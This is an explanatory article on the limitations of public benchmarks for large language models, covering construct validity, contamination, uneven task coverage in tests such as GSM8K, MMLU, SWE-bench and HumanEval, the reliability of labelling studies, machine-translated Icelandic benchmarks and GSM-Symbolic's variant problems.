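# Limitations of Public Benchmarks for Large Language Models: Narrow Coverage, Synthetic Prompts and Single-Answer Grading

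## What does a benchmark score claim?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue any text it receives, which lets it answer questions, write essays and produce code. Developers, buyers and regulators compare these models mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and people use it to support a claim about what a model can do. The model responds to every item, a program marks the responses, and the share marked correct is the model's score.

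Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace benchmarking to the early 1960s, when computer buyers compared machines on standard jobs. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, adopted a similar scheme, in which a referee scored competitors on a public dataset. These benchmarks tested jobs that people wanted done. Many benchmarks for language models are meant to measure something vaguer, such as "reasoning" or "language understanding". Psychologists call this sort of ability a construct, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) stresses that a benchmark measures reasoning only indirectly, whereas a ruler measures length itself.

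### From a score to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a construct (which it calls a "phenomenon"), a task, a scoring rule and a claim. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems written by people, with about 1,000 reserved for the test. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at OpenAI and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

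For GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to read a short story problem and produce a number. The scoring rule is exact match, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) also uses for GSM8K. A response counts only if its final answer equals the reference answer that the benchmark's makers stored with the problem. The claim is whatever a reader concludes from the score, which can range from "this model solves school word problems" to "this model can reason".

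In one of the three sample problems in the GSM8K paper, Tina has 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That makes 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, so 14 sodas are left. The reference answer is 11 because the printed solution adds a stray 3, so exact match would mark a model's correct answer of 14 wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that break them, so this example is presumably unrepresentative.

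Suppose a model scores 80% on the GSM8K test and someone concludes that it is good at mathematics. That conclusion depends on four assumptions.

1. The marks are right. Tina's sodas show how a correct response can lose. A wrong one can also win, since some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning and the rule looks only at the number. Grading against a single answer attacks this step.
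2. The model would do about as well on other problems of the same kind. Chance alone blurs this a little: with 1,000 items the standard error of an 80% score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either way. With 164 items the interval is about 6 points. Little variety among the problems does damage that this formula misses, because a thousand items that are really variations on fifty amount to a much shorter test.
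3. School word problems can stand for mathematics. GSM8K has no proofs and nothing beyond early algebra. Narrow coverage is the weakness here.
4. What holds in the test holds in use. People who want help with a sum do not always supply exactly the right numbers in three tidy sentences. Artificial prompts break the link at this point.

Evidence for one of these steps does not support the next. Perfect grading, for example, would not broaden GSM8K's narrow coverage. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) sorts critics of benchmarks by how far along this chain of steps their criticism reaches. Bean and colleagues find GSM8K generally valid for claims about grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more doubtful when readers take the score as evidence of "logical reasoning", which is a problem at the third step.

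### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s with tests of personality and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to validate a test when there is no agreed standard outside it to compare scores with. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks can compare their scores with their later work, without needing to know what the task measures, but a test of "anxiety proneness" has no such check. The paper recommends gathering several kinds of evidence instead. In one hypothetical example, a test correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The high correlation supports interpreting the scores as a measure of anxiety, and the weak ones count against interpreting them as a measure of academic aspiration.

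Testers now sort such evidence under several names.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | How far is the score evidence for a claim about the construct? | A GSM8K score is good evidence about school word problems and weaker evidence about reasoning in general. |
| Content | Do the items cover all important parts of the construct? | A mathematics test without geometry falls short. |
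| Ecological | Do test conditions resemble those of real use? | A coding test with a complete specification is unlike a customer's vague bug report. |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same construct? | Models that lead on one mathematics benchmark should lead on others. |
| Discriminant | Do scores part ways with tests of different constructs? | A mathematics score should follow another mathematics score more closely than a history score. |
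| Predictive | Do scores forecast later performance? | Models with higher coding scores should fix more bugs after a company deploys them. |

A careful designer can secure content validity before any model takes the test by defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically, as Cronbach and Meehl recommend. Establishing convergent and discriminant validity requires actual scores, preferably from many models on many tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues, for example, that there is no good reason to think several mathematics benchmarks measure the same construct unless their scores converge to some degree.

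*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked models. Capability benchmarks for different constructs, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed with each other as strongly as benchmarks for the same construct did. Sometimes two benchmarks with the same score format or task structure agreed better than two with the same construct. The construct labels may mean little, or some models may be better at nearly everything, which every test picks up. In either case, a "reasoning" score is less specific to reasoning than its name suggests.

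Predictive validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) ties to performance in real deployment, is less well established because data are lacking. According to Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025), few benchmarks come with any evidence that high scores go with good performance on tasks people care about. Repeating the test does not provide that evidence, since, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of the construct it is meant to measure.

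### Two ways for a test to fail

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a property of the meaning given to a score, not of the test itself. The same GSM8K result can therefore be valid for a modest claim but not for a grand one.

Messick's account of validity is disputed. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares it with two rivals. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom's account requires the construct to exist and to cause the scores. Cronbach and Meehl's bases validity on a web of predicted relations between constructs and measurements, the "nomological network" of the title. The paper favors Cronbach and Meehl's account because it does not depend on whether a language model really has something inside it that deserves to be called "reasoning". Messick's account is the most practical of the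 three for someone who only needs to read a score, because it starts from the claim.

Messick describes two ways a test can go wrong. It may leave out part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation, or its score may depend on something besides the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. He thought that every assessment suffers from both.

A benchmark score can be too low or too high when the test also measures something other than the skill it is meant to assess. A history test written in difficult prose marks down pupils who know the history but read badly. Strict output formats can lower language models' scores in a similar way. In Bean and colleagues' survey, 21.1% of the benchmarks require a structured format, such as the data notation JSON, which can be hard to produce in itself. Scores are too high when a clue in the wording of the options lets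 a pupil or a model pick the right one without the knowledge the question was meant to test. Leaving out part of the skill also distorts scores, making them too high for models that are weak on that part and too low for models that are strong on it.

Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on what the score is meant to measure. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what a test of "mathematical power" measures, a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Arithmetic has the same ambiguity in GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues found that their models often got the arithmetic wrong, so they trained them to call a calculator, whose result replaced the model's own. This removes an irrelevant source of error if the score is meant to measure reasoning, but it removes part of the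 subject if the score is meant to measure the ability to do school mathematics unaided.

### Five more benchmarks

GSM8K will return often, and so will five others: three of question answering and two of programming.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources. Random guessing scores 25%. Expert-level accuracy is estimated at about 89.8%, with educated guesses filling gaps in the data.

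By 2024 the leading models scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*, with 12,032 questions in 14 fields. They first removed 5,886 MMLU questions that most of a panel of eight smaller models could answer. Each question in the new benchmark has up to ten options, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote the additional wrong options.

GPQA is smaller and much harder. It has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant field score 65%, while skilled outsiders score 34% after half an hour with the open web (Rein and Bowman, *GPQA*, 2023). Many evaluations use only the Diamond subset, which *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes as the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong.

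*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems in which the model completes a function from its name and description. HumanEval grades the code by running tests on it, an average of 7.7 per problem, because comparing it with one stored solution would reject the many other correct programs.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on whole projects rather than single functions, using 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects that average 438,000 lines of code. The model edits the code, and the project's own tests determine whether the edit worked. Auditors have since questioned whether those tests are sound.

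### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data. Public benchmarks are at risk because models train on much of the public web, where these benchmarks are posted. Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote HumanEval by hand because of this risk. Their model had trained on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and more than ten public collections there held solutions to problems from just one programming-contest site.

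In a milder form of this problem, a model that has seen many items of one type can learn their regularities and score higher without memorising answers or reasoning any better, as Fodor explains. Developers who tune each new model until it does well on a popular benchmark can produce much the same effect without copying any items.

This threat is separate from the four weaknesses because it depends on the relation between the benchmark and the model being tested. A benchmark can be broad, varied, realistic, marked without error and fair to every model trained before its release, yet useless for the next model if that model saw the questions in training. In Messick's scheme this is irrelevant easiness, which he illustrates with a reading test whose passage some of the pupils already know.

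In practice, contamination is hard to distinguish from other explanations for a score. A model that does well on published items and badly on fresh ones may have memorised the published set. It may also have a real but brittle skill that fails when the wording changes, or the old items may have covered only the part of the subject where it is strong. Fodor cites SciEval, a science benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy in physics fell from 65% on fixed public questions to 26% on newly generated ones, and attributes the drop to contamination. That may well be right, but unless the two sets are equally hard, the drop fits the other explanations too. Bean and colleagues are a little more careful about GSM8K, where scores fall on new but similar problems, and call contamination the "likely" cause.

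Comparing older tasks with newer ones is a cleaner check. Jimenez and colleagues split their SWE-bench tasks at the start of 2023. When given the files that needed editing, Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the earlier tasks and 4.23% of the later ones. The small gap is mildly reassuring, but with so few successes in either group, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

### Why more rooms do not help

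Raji and colleagues argue that widening a benchmark can never make it broad enough to support a claim about general ability. MMLU, for example, attempted to be broader by covering 57 subjects. But every dataset, they argue, is specific, finite and the product of a particular context, so it cannot represent ability in general. Their title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that promises everything in the whole wide world. After walking through several rooms, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. They compare a general benchmark to this museum, which cannot hold the whole world no matter how many rooms it adds.

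Much of the evidence concerns how benchmark builders chose their tasks and data. GLUE was a leading test of "general language understanding" before the present generation of models. Its makers started with 30 proposals from colleagues, dropped some because of licences, awkward formats or too little room for improvement, and kept eight or nine tasks. This procedure did not map out what understanding a language involves. The resulting tasks were all in English and neglected negation and pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. ImageNet, a similarly prominent test of recognising objects in pictures, took 45% of its images from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Readers quickly forgot these limits. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called it a milestone toward general AI.

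MMLU is newer and far broader than GLUE, but its 57 subjects also depended on what students could find for free. Hendrycks and colleagues note that 57 is also the number of Atari games in the collection that researchers had long used to test game-playing programs.

A general benchmark cannot be a representative sample of "general ability", because nobody has a list of the tasks that make up language understanding. A sample can be small and still informative, as when a poll of a thousand people reveals a good deal about a country of fifty million, but the pollster knows which population to draw from. Without a defined population, 15,908 questions are no more representative than 500 if both sets were chosen for convenience. Cronbach and Meehl's procedure for establishing content validity starts with defining the universe of items, which nobody can do for a general benchmark.

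A score averaged over many subjects is also hard to interpret, because it treats the same accuracy as equally good in every subject. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but that someone checking whether a mushroom is safe to eat will want 99% or better.

Proponents of this argument still want benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks in a known context. For broad questions, they would use other methods, such as close analysis of a system's errors.

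### A survey of 445 benchmarks

Whereas Raji and colleagues argued from two famous cases, Bean and colleagues surveyed the literature, starting with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. The survey covered three of the conferences from 2018 to 2024 and the other three from 2020 to 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reduced these to 522. On a trial sample of 50 papers that people had also sorted, the model kept 8 of the 9 that belonged and wrongly included 2 others.

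Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the 522 papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about its construct, task, scoring rule and claims. A second reviewer mapped the answers onto standard categories, and the first checked the result.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Constructed tasks | 40.7% (28.5% use nothing else) |
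| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Items from an earlier benchmark | 42.6% |
| Items that a language model generated | 31.2% |
| Convenience sampling | 39.3% (12.3% use nothing else) |
| Random sampling | 17.1% |
| Exact match | 81.3% (40.7% use nothing else) |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence for the benchmark's own construct validity | 53.4% |

A constructed task, such as reading an invented conversation and answering questions about what each speaker believes, exists only for the test. Convenience sampling means using whatever dataset is readily available. Benchmarks that reuse AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, show the risk. AIME problems use numbers that work out neatly by hand, so a score on them is a poor guide to how well a model handles large numbers.

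The 39.3% combines the 12.3% that relied only on convenience samples with the 27.0% that used them in part. The paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0%. They also put the share of benchmarks that generate synthetic examples at 47.5%, while the results put it at 31.2%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Some rows of the table are more reliable than others. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 of the papers, and their agreement across 30 questions averaged a kappa of 0.524. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If reviewers agree on a share P of the papers and the question has k possible answers, the version that Bean and colleagues use is (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. An average of 0.524 is moderate, but agreement varied widely by question. It was 0.512 on the scoring rule and 0.561 on where the items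 came from, but only 0.146 on how realistic the task was and 0.122 on the sampling method. The rows on exact match and model-generated items are therefore reasonably reliable, while those on constructed tasks and convenience samples are rough. Agreement was lowest, at 0.073, on whether a paper defines its construct. The survey reports that 78.2% do, but the two reviewers agreed on this yes-or-no question only 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from random answers.

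The survey's sample also contains only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It ends in 2024 and so excludes nearly two years of later work. The survey makes eight recommendations for better practice.

Bean and colleagues found at least one weakness in nearly every paper, but these results do not show that many benchmarks are "largely useless", the conclusion *The Benchmark Trap* draws from them. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test, and Bean and colleagues themselves accept GSM8K as a valid test for claims about school mathematics.

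By one measure, few benchmark papers claimed more than they set out to test. When the survey asked whether a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition, reviewers answered yes 435 times and no 18 times, and they agreed well on this question (kappa = 0.854). Misleading claims must therefore arise mainly elsewhere, either because the test items don't match the definition or because someone else later quotes the score without the definition.

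## How much of a capability do the questions cover?

A benchmark with sound questions and correct marking can still mislead if it has too much of one kind of task and too little of another. For example, scores on school word problems can misrepresent a model's ability in mathematics as a whole, and a simple calculation shows how large the error can be.

### A weighting error

Sort the tasks into kinds. Let pᵢ be the model's success rate on tasks of kind i, and let wᵢ be that kind's share of the test. Then

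score = Σ wᵢpᵢ

A claim about the model usually concerns a different mixture of questions, in which kind i has share vᵢ. The reader wants to know Σ vᵢpᵢ, so the score is off by Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)pᵢ.

Suppose a company tests a model mostly on code, but its staff mostly want help with writing and advice.

| Kind of task | Success rate | Share of test | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.9 | 80% | 10% |
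| Writing | 0.6 | 10% | 50% |
| Advice | 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| Overall success | | 83% | 59% |

The score is 24 points too high, although every question is fair and every mark is right.

If the model were equally good at every task, the mix of tasks in the test would not affect its score. Otherwise the error is at most the gap between the model's best and worst success rates, multiplied by the fraction of the test that would have to change to match real use. In the example, that is 40 points × 0.7, or 28 points. The score is too high when tasks the model does well make up more of the test than of real use, and too low when they make up less.

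Rankings can change too. A rival with success rates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 would score 71% on the test, 12 points behind, but 75% in use, 16 points ahead. Such reversals are rarer if models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at the others.

A reader who has the success rate for each kind of task can recalculate the overall score with the right shares, but the result will be less precise. If the test has 1,000 items, only 200 of them cover writing and advice, and giving those 200 more weight raises the standard error from about 1.1 points to 3.2. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of task that has no items, because the model's performance on it doesn't affect the score.

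The right shares depend on the claim. For a claim about chatbots, the shares might come from records of what people ask. Three recent studies compared benchmarks with the US labour market, the work of a bank and the EU's rules on AI risk.

### Which work goes untested?

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Agents are models that carry out a task step by step in an environment such as a web browser. O*NET sorts occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and describes what people do in them with 41 work activities, such as "getting information". OpenAI's GPT-5 read each task's instructions and picked every job family and work activity that applied. Because many benchmarks repeat similar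 tasks, the researchers sampled 10,288 tasks, adding them in batches of five until new batches contributed few new categories.

The "computer and mathematical" job family dominates the benchmarks, mostly with programming, but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management gets 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. The researchers estimate that 88% of management tasks and about 70% of tasks in the other two families are digital, so benchmarks for software agents could cover much of this work. The activities tested are mainly getting information and working with computers, with little on dealing with other people.

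The study also reports that the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the job families and 85.4% of the work activities. But a single example is enough for a family to count as covered, so management counts as covered with its 1.4%. Coverage therefore shows only whether wᵢ in the formula is above zero.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, by Hudson (2026) of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, sorts 452 benchmarks with publicly reported results into the same 41 activities and finds that they cover 24. The other 17 are mostly physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, coaching, staffing and negotiating. The lack of negotiation benchmarks matters for a claim about office work, though the lack of vehicle benchmarks hardly does. Coverage of the 24 is also very uneven, with 328 benchmarks listed under "processing information", three under working directly with the public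 and two under developing objectives and strategies.

Hudson's purpose was to reweight public benchmark results for a bank. The method rates models on each activity and averages the ratings for the activities that matter to each part of the business, such as payments or regulatory compliance. If no benchmark covers any of those activities, that part of the business gets no score.

The tasks that matter to regulators may be ones that nobody wants a model to perform. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that developers should evaluate in models that could pose large-scale risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, the social-bias test BBQ and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled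 the questions.

It found no questions on three of the capabilities: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. There were five questions on autonomy, 31 on offensive hacking, and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact.

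### How reliable are the labels?

All three studies depend on somebody's judgement of what a question tests. Wang and colleagues describe their human check in two ways. In the main text, two annotators checked 90 examples, with agreement of about 90%. In the appendix, three annotators checked 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% to 93%. Either way, up to a tenth of the labels are open to dispute.

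Labeling errors matter most for the smallest categories. If GPT-5 had filed one example in a hundred under computing when it belonged under law, law's true share would be 1.3% instead of 0.3%. That is still tiny, so an error of this size would change the exact figure but not the general finding. One of the disputed tasks was to build a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or as programming. Some of computing's dominance must come from choices like this, since people write software about every other subject.

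The labels in *Bench-2-CoP* are less reliable. Gemini's labels agreed well with expert labels on 597 questions, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. But Gemini labelled 6,649 MMLU questions as testing the ability to process several kinds of media, although MMLU is all text. Prandi and colleagues accept that this is an artefact of questions that describe a diagram in words. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is implausible for exam questions.

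The hallucination figure has a similar problem. Gemini counted 88,648 MMLU questions towards it, in effect because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. By that standard, nearly every quiz tests for hallucination. The labelling was much stricter for automated AI research, where none of the questions in MMLU's machine learning subject counted. That seems right, since answering an exam question is not doing research, but the same strictness would have removed most of the hallucination labels. The 61.6% therefore means little. The zeros are more believable, because such a generous labeller would probably have found some relevant questions if there had been many.

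Hudson assigned the benchmarks to activities by hand and does not report that a second person checked the assignments. Some assignments are loose. WMT23, a translation test, appears under "assisting and caring for others", and 107 benchmarks, many of them about reading charts, documents and photographs, appear under inspecting equipment, structures or materials. A stricter reader would have counted fewer than 24 activities as covered.

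Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, by contrast, cover 35 of the same 41 activities. Part of the difference comes from the labelling. GPT-5 found 24 activities in GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, while Hudson assigned versions of GDPval to at most a dozen.

### Which benchmarks did the studies include?

Prandi and colleagues chose most of their six benchmarks from those that five large developers commonly report. They excluded coding and mathematics tests as less relevant to safety. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, although they list OpenAI and Anthropic as using it. This omission helps to explain why they found so few questions on biological threats. Specialised tests also existed for automated AI research. Wang and colleagues include two, MLE-Bench with 82 tasks and MLGym with 19.

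*Bench-2-CoP* acknowledges that its sample excludes specialised evaluations. It argues that the sample reflects what developers routinely publish as evidence, and that confidential testing by outside organisations does nothing for public accountability. That is a fair point about the six benchmarks. But the paper also describes its zeros as a blind spot in the whole "evaluation ecosystem". Six mostly general-purpose tests cannot establish that, and the paper itself warns regulators against basing broad claims on narrow samples.

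The sample includes 115,700 MMLU questions, but MMLU has only 15,908. The surplus is about as large as the collection of training questions from other tests that comes with MMLU's public download. If the surplus came from there, roughly half of the sample's 194,955 questions are counted as MMLU questions but are not on the test. The zeros would still hold, but this is another reason to ignore the raw counts.

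The labour-market study by Wang and colleagues included only agent benchmarks, so a multiple-choice law exam does not count towards its coverage of legal work. The researchers say that single-step tests already provide good coverage of many fields that agent benchmarks neglect. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain about two-thirds of the 72,342 tasks, but the researchers sampled only a few hundred from each, as they did from most of the others. The reported shares are therefore closer to an average over benchmarks than to a count of all the tasks.

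Hudson relied on LLM Stats, a website that collects published scores. Its 452 entries include more than ten versions of MMLU, so they are less varied than 452 separate benchmarks would be. The site can also leave out relevant benchmarks. Hudson found no public benchmark for resolving conflicts and negotiating, but Wang and colleagues' list includes Sotopia, which tests social skills in simulated encounters.

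The two studies of work used different benchmarks and labellers, but both found many tests of handling information at a computer and few of managing or dealing with people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks being easier to build when the instructions are short and a program can check the result.

### Narrowness inside programming

Programming gets more attention than any other kind of work, but its best-known benchmarks are also narrow. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept only accepted changes that resolved a reported issue, altered the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 850 of them, or 37%, come from Django, a framework for building websites.

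SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests, draws even more heavily on a few projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half of its tasks come from Django and more than 80% from just five projects. A model that improved by ten points on Django alone would gain almost five points overall. Jimenez and colleagues found that success rates differed between projects for the models they tested, so the mix of projects affects the overall score.

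Most of the tasks are also of one type. Bug fixes make up 87% of SWE-bench Verified, new features 9% and reorganisation of existing code 4%. The developers who checked the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer could do 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. These estimates may be too low. When engineers attempted four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes for the evaluation group METR, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are far too few to correct the estimates, but even tasks of these lengths are small jobs for a professional engineer.

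Brand and Denain attribute this narrowness to how the benchmark's makers selected tasks. Requiring an accepted change with its own tests favours small, isolated bugs, and the human check then removes issues with vague descriptions. Removing them makes grading more reliable, but the test becomes less representative because much of an engineer's job is working out what a vague request means.

Later benchmarks are broader. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists successors in Java, Go, Rust, Swift and other languages, and one for performance problems. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, whose makers wrote new tasks for 91 projects.

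| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 | Python |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | Python |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 39 | Java, Go, Rust and others |
| Rust-SWE-bench | 500 | 34 | Rust |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | Five languages |

In Rust-SWE-bench, 52% of the tasks are bug fixes and 27% are new features, according to *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026). The heavy emphasis on bugs in SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't represent all software maintenance, although the two analyses may have distinguished bugs from features differently. Broader benchmarks can also give less precise scores if they have fewer tasks. With 113 tasks, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points either way, twice as wide as with 500.

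HumanEval covers a narrow range of programming concepts. In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) asked five postgraduate students to read all 164 problems and pick, from a list of 38 concepts, the one that mattered most for solving each problem. Five elementary concepts, including mathematics and basic data structures, accounted for 72.1% of the problems. Fourteen concepts, including trees, graphs and linked lists, never appeared. By majority vote, the students rated 84.8% of the problems easy and only one (0.6%) hard.

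The method exaggerates the gaps somewhat. Each problem gets only one label, so a concept that plays a supporting part in several problems can still count as absent. The students could also use brute force, trying every possibility instead of using a faster algorithm, so a problem suited to an advanced technique could get an elementary label. Still, correcting for these effects probably wouldn't make HumanEval a broad test.

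The right mixture of concepts is less clear. Yadav and colleagues took their 38 concepts from websites where programmers practise for contests and job interviews, and their benchmark covers the concepts nearly equally. Working programmers spend far more time on control flow than on maximum-flow algorithms, so equal shares are not obviously closer to real use than HumanEval's. GPT-4 solved only 12.4% of the new problems on its first attempt, but four-fifths of the problems are of medium or high difficulty, so the low score cannot be attributed to breadth alone.

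### Testing in English

The same weighting problem applies to human languages. A benchmark with only English questions gives every other language zero weight, so reweighting its results can't show how well a model does in Icelandic. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, note that English and a few other well-resourced languages dominate benchmarking. A common remedy is to machine-translate the English questions.

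Machine-translated benchmarks work badly for Icelandic. Three researchers graded samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. They judged none of the 250 examples from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to be valid. They judged fewer than 10% of the sampled questions from a machine-translated MMLU to be valid, though that sample had only 28 questions and the graders often disagreed. They found no severely flawed examples in a sample from a version of the WinoGrande reasoning test that people had translated and adapted.

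Translation errors can affect scores. In one reading-comprehension question, all the options are meant to be places, but the correct one, Turkey, appears as *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for the bird. The benchmark's makers had said that they used no machine translation. Ingimundarson and colleagues concede that a model may sometimes understand a clumsy translation and answer correctly anyway, so the share of flawed questions does not measure how far scores are off. A test translated into Icelandic can also keep its American or British subject matter and so cover nothing specific to Iceland.

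### A narrow test with a narrow label

A narrow test can still be good if its label is equally narrow. A reader can remove the error by restricting the claim until vᵢ matches wᵢ. Brand and Denain do this for SWE-bench Verified when they say that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects without help. This claim is useful and requires no assumptions about mobile apps or system design.

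Even this label is slightly too broad for the test, because most engineers work on private code that models have not seen, whereas Django is public and familiar to them. The label is also accurate only if the grading is correct, which is now in question. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), and Epoch AI now marks the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

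Some benchmarks have names that indicate their limits. Google's MBPP, a set of 974 short Python exercises, stands for "Mostly Basic Programming Problems", and students in a study by Yadav and colleagues rated 89.6% of a sample as easy. Readers get no such indication from "Massive Multitask Language Understanding". But an accurate name doesn't supply the missing evidence. If the company in the first example called its test a coding test, the 83% would be much less misleading, but the company would still know very little about the writing and advice that make up 90% of what its staff want.

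## Does solving a problem mean solving its variants?

A benchmark can cover the right kinds of task but test each kind with nearly identical questions. School word problems, for instance, often share a structure, and their numbers are mostly small. A model may do well because it has learned these particular questions, or because it can handle numbers in this range. Researchers check for this by changing the questions and comparing the scores.

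To create variants of a problem, researchers usually begin by turning it into a template. One GSM8K problem describes 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls. The number of bouncy balls is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. A template replaces the numbers with variables, sets a range for each and adds conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program can then draw new numbers, such as 300 toys with 60 blocks, 45 animals and 70 rings, and calculate the new answer, 125. Researchers can also change the names, add a clause or reword the text.

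A lower score on the variants is ambiguous, like any other drop on fresh questions. The original score overstated the model's ability to solve word problems in general if the model had memorised answers or uses a brittle method, but not if the variants are simply harder.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right. They tested 25 models, most of them small.

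Some sets of variants are made harder by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs less per minute after the first 10 minutes. The hardest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10.

Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

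| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

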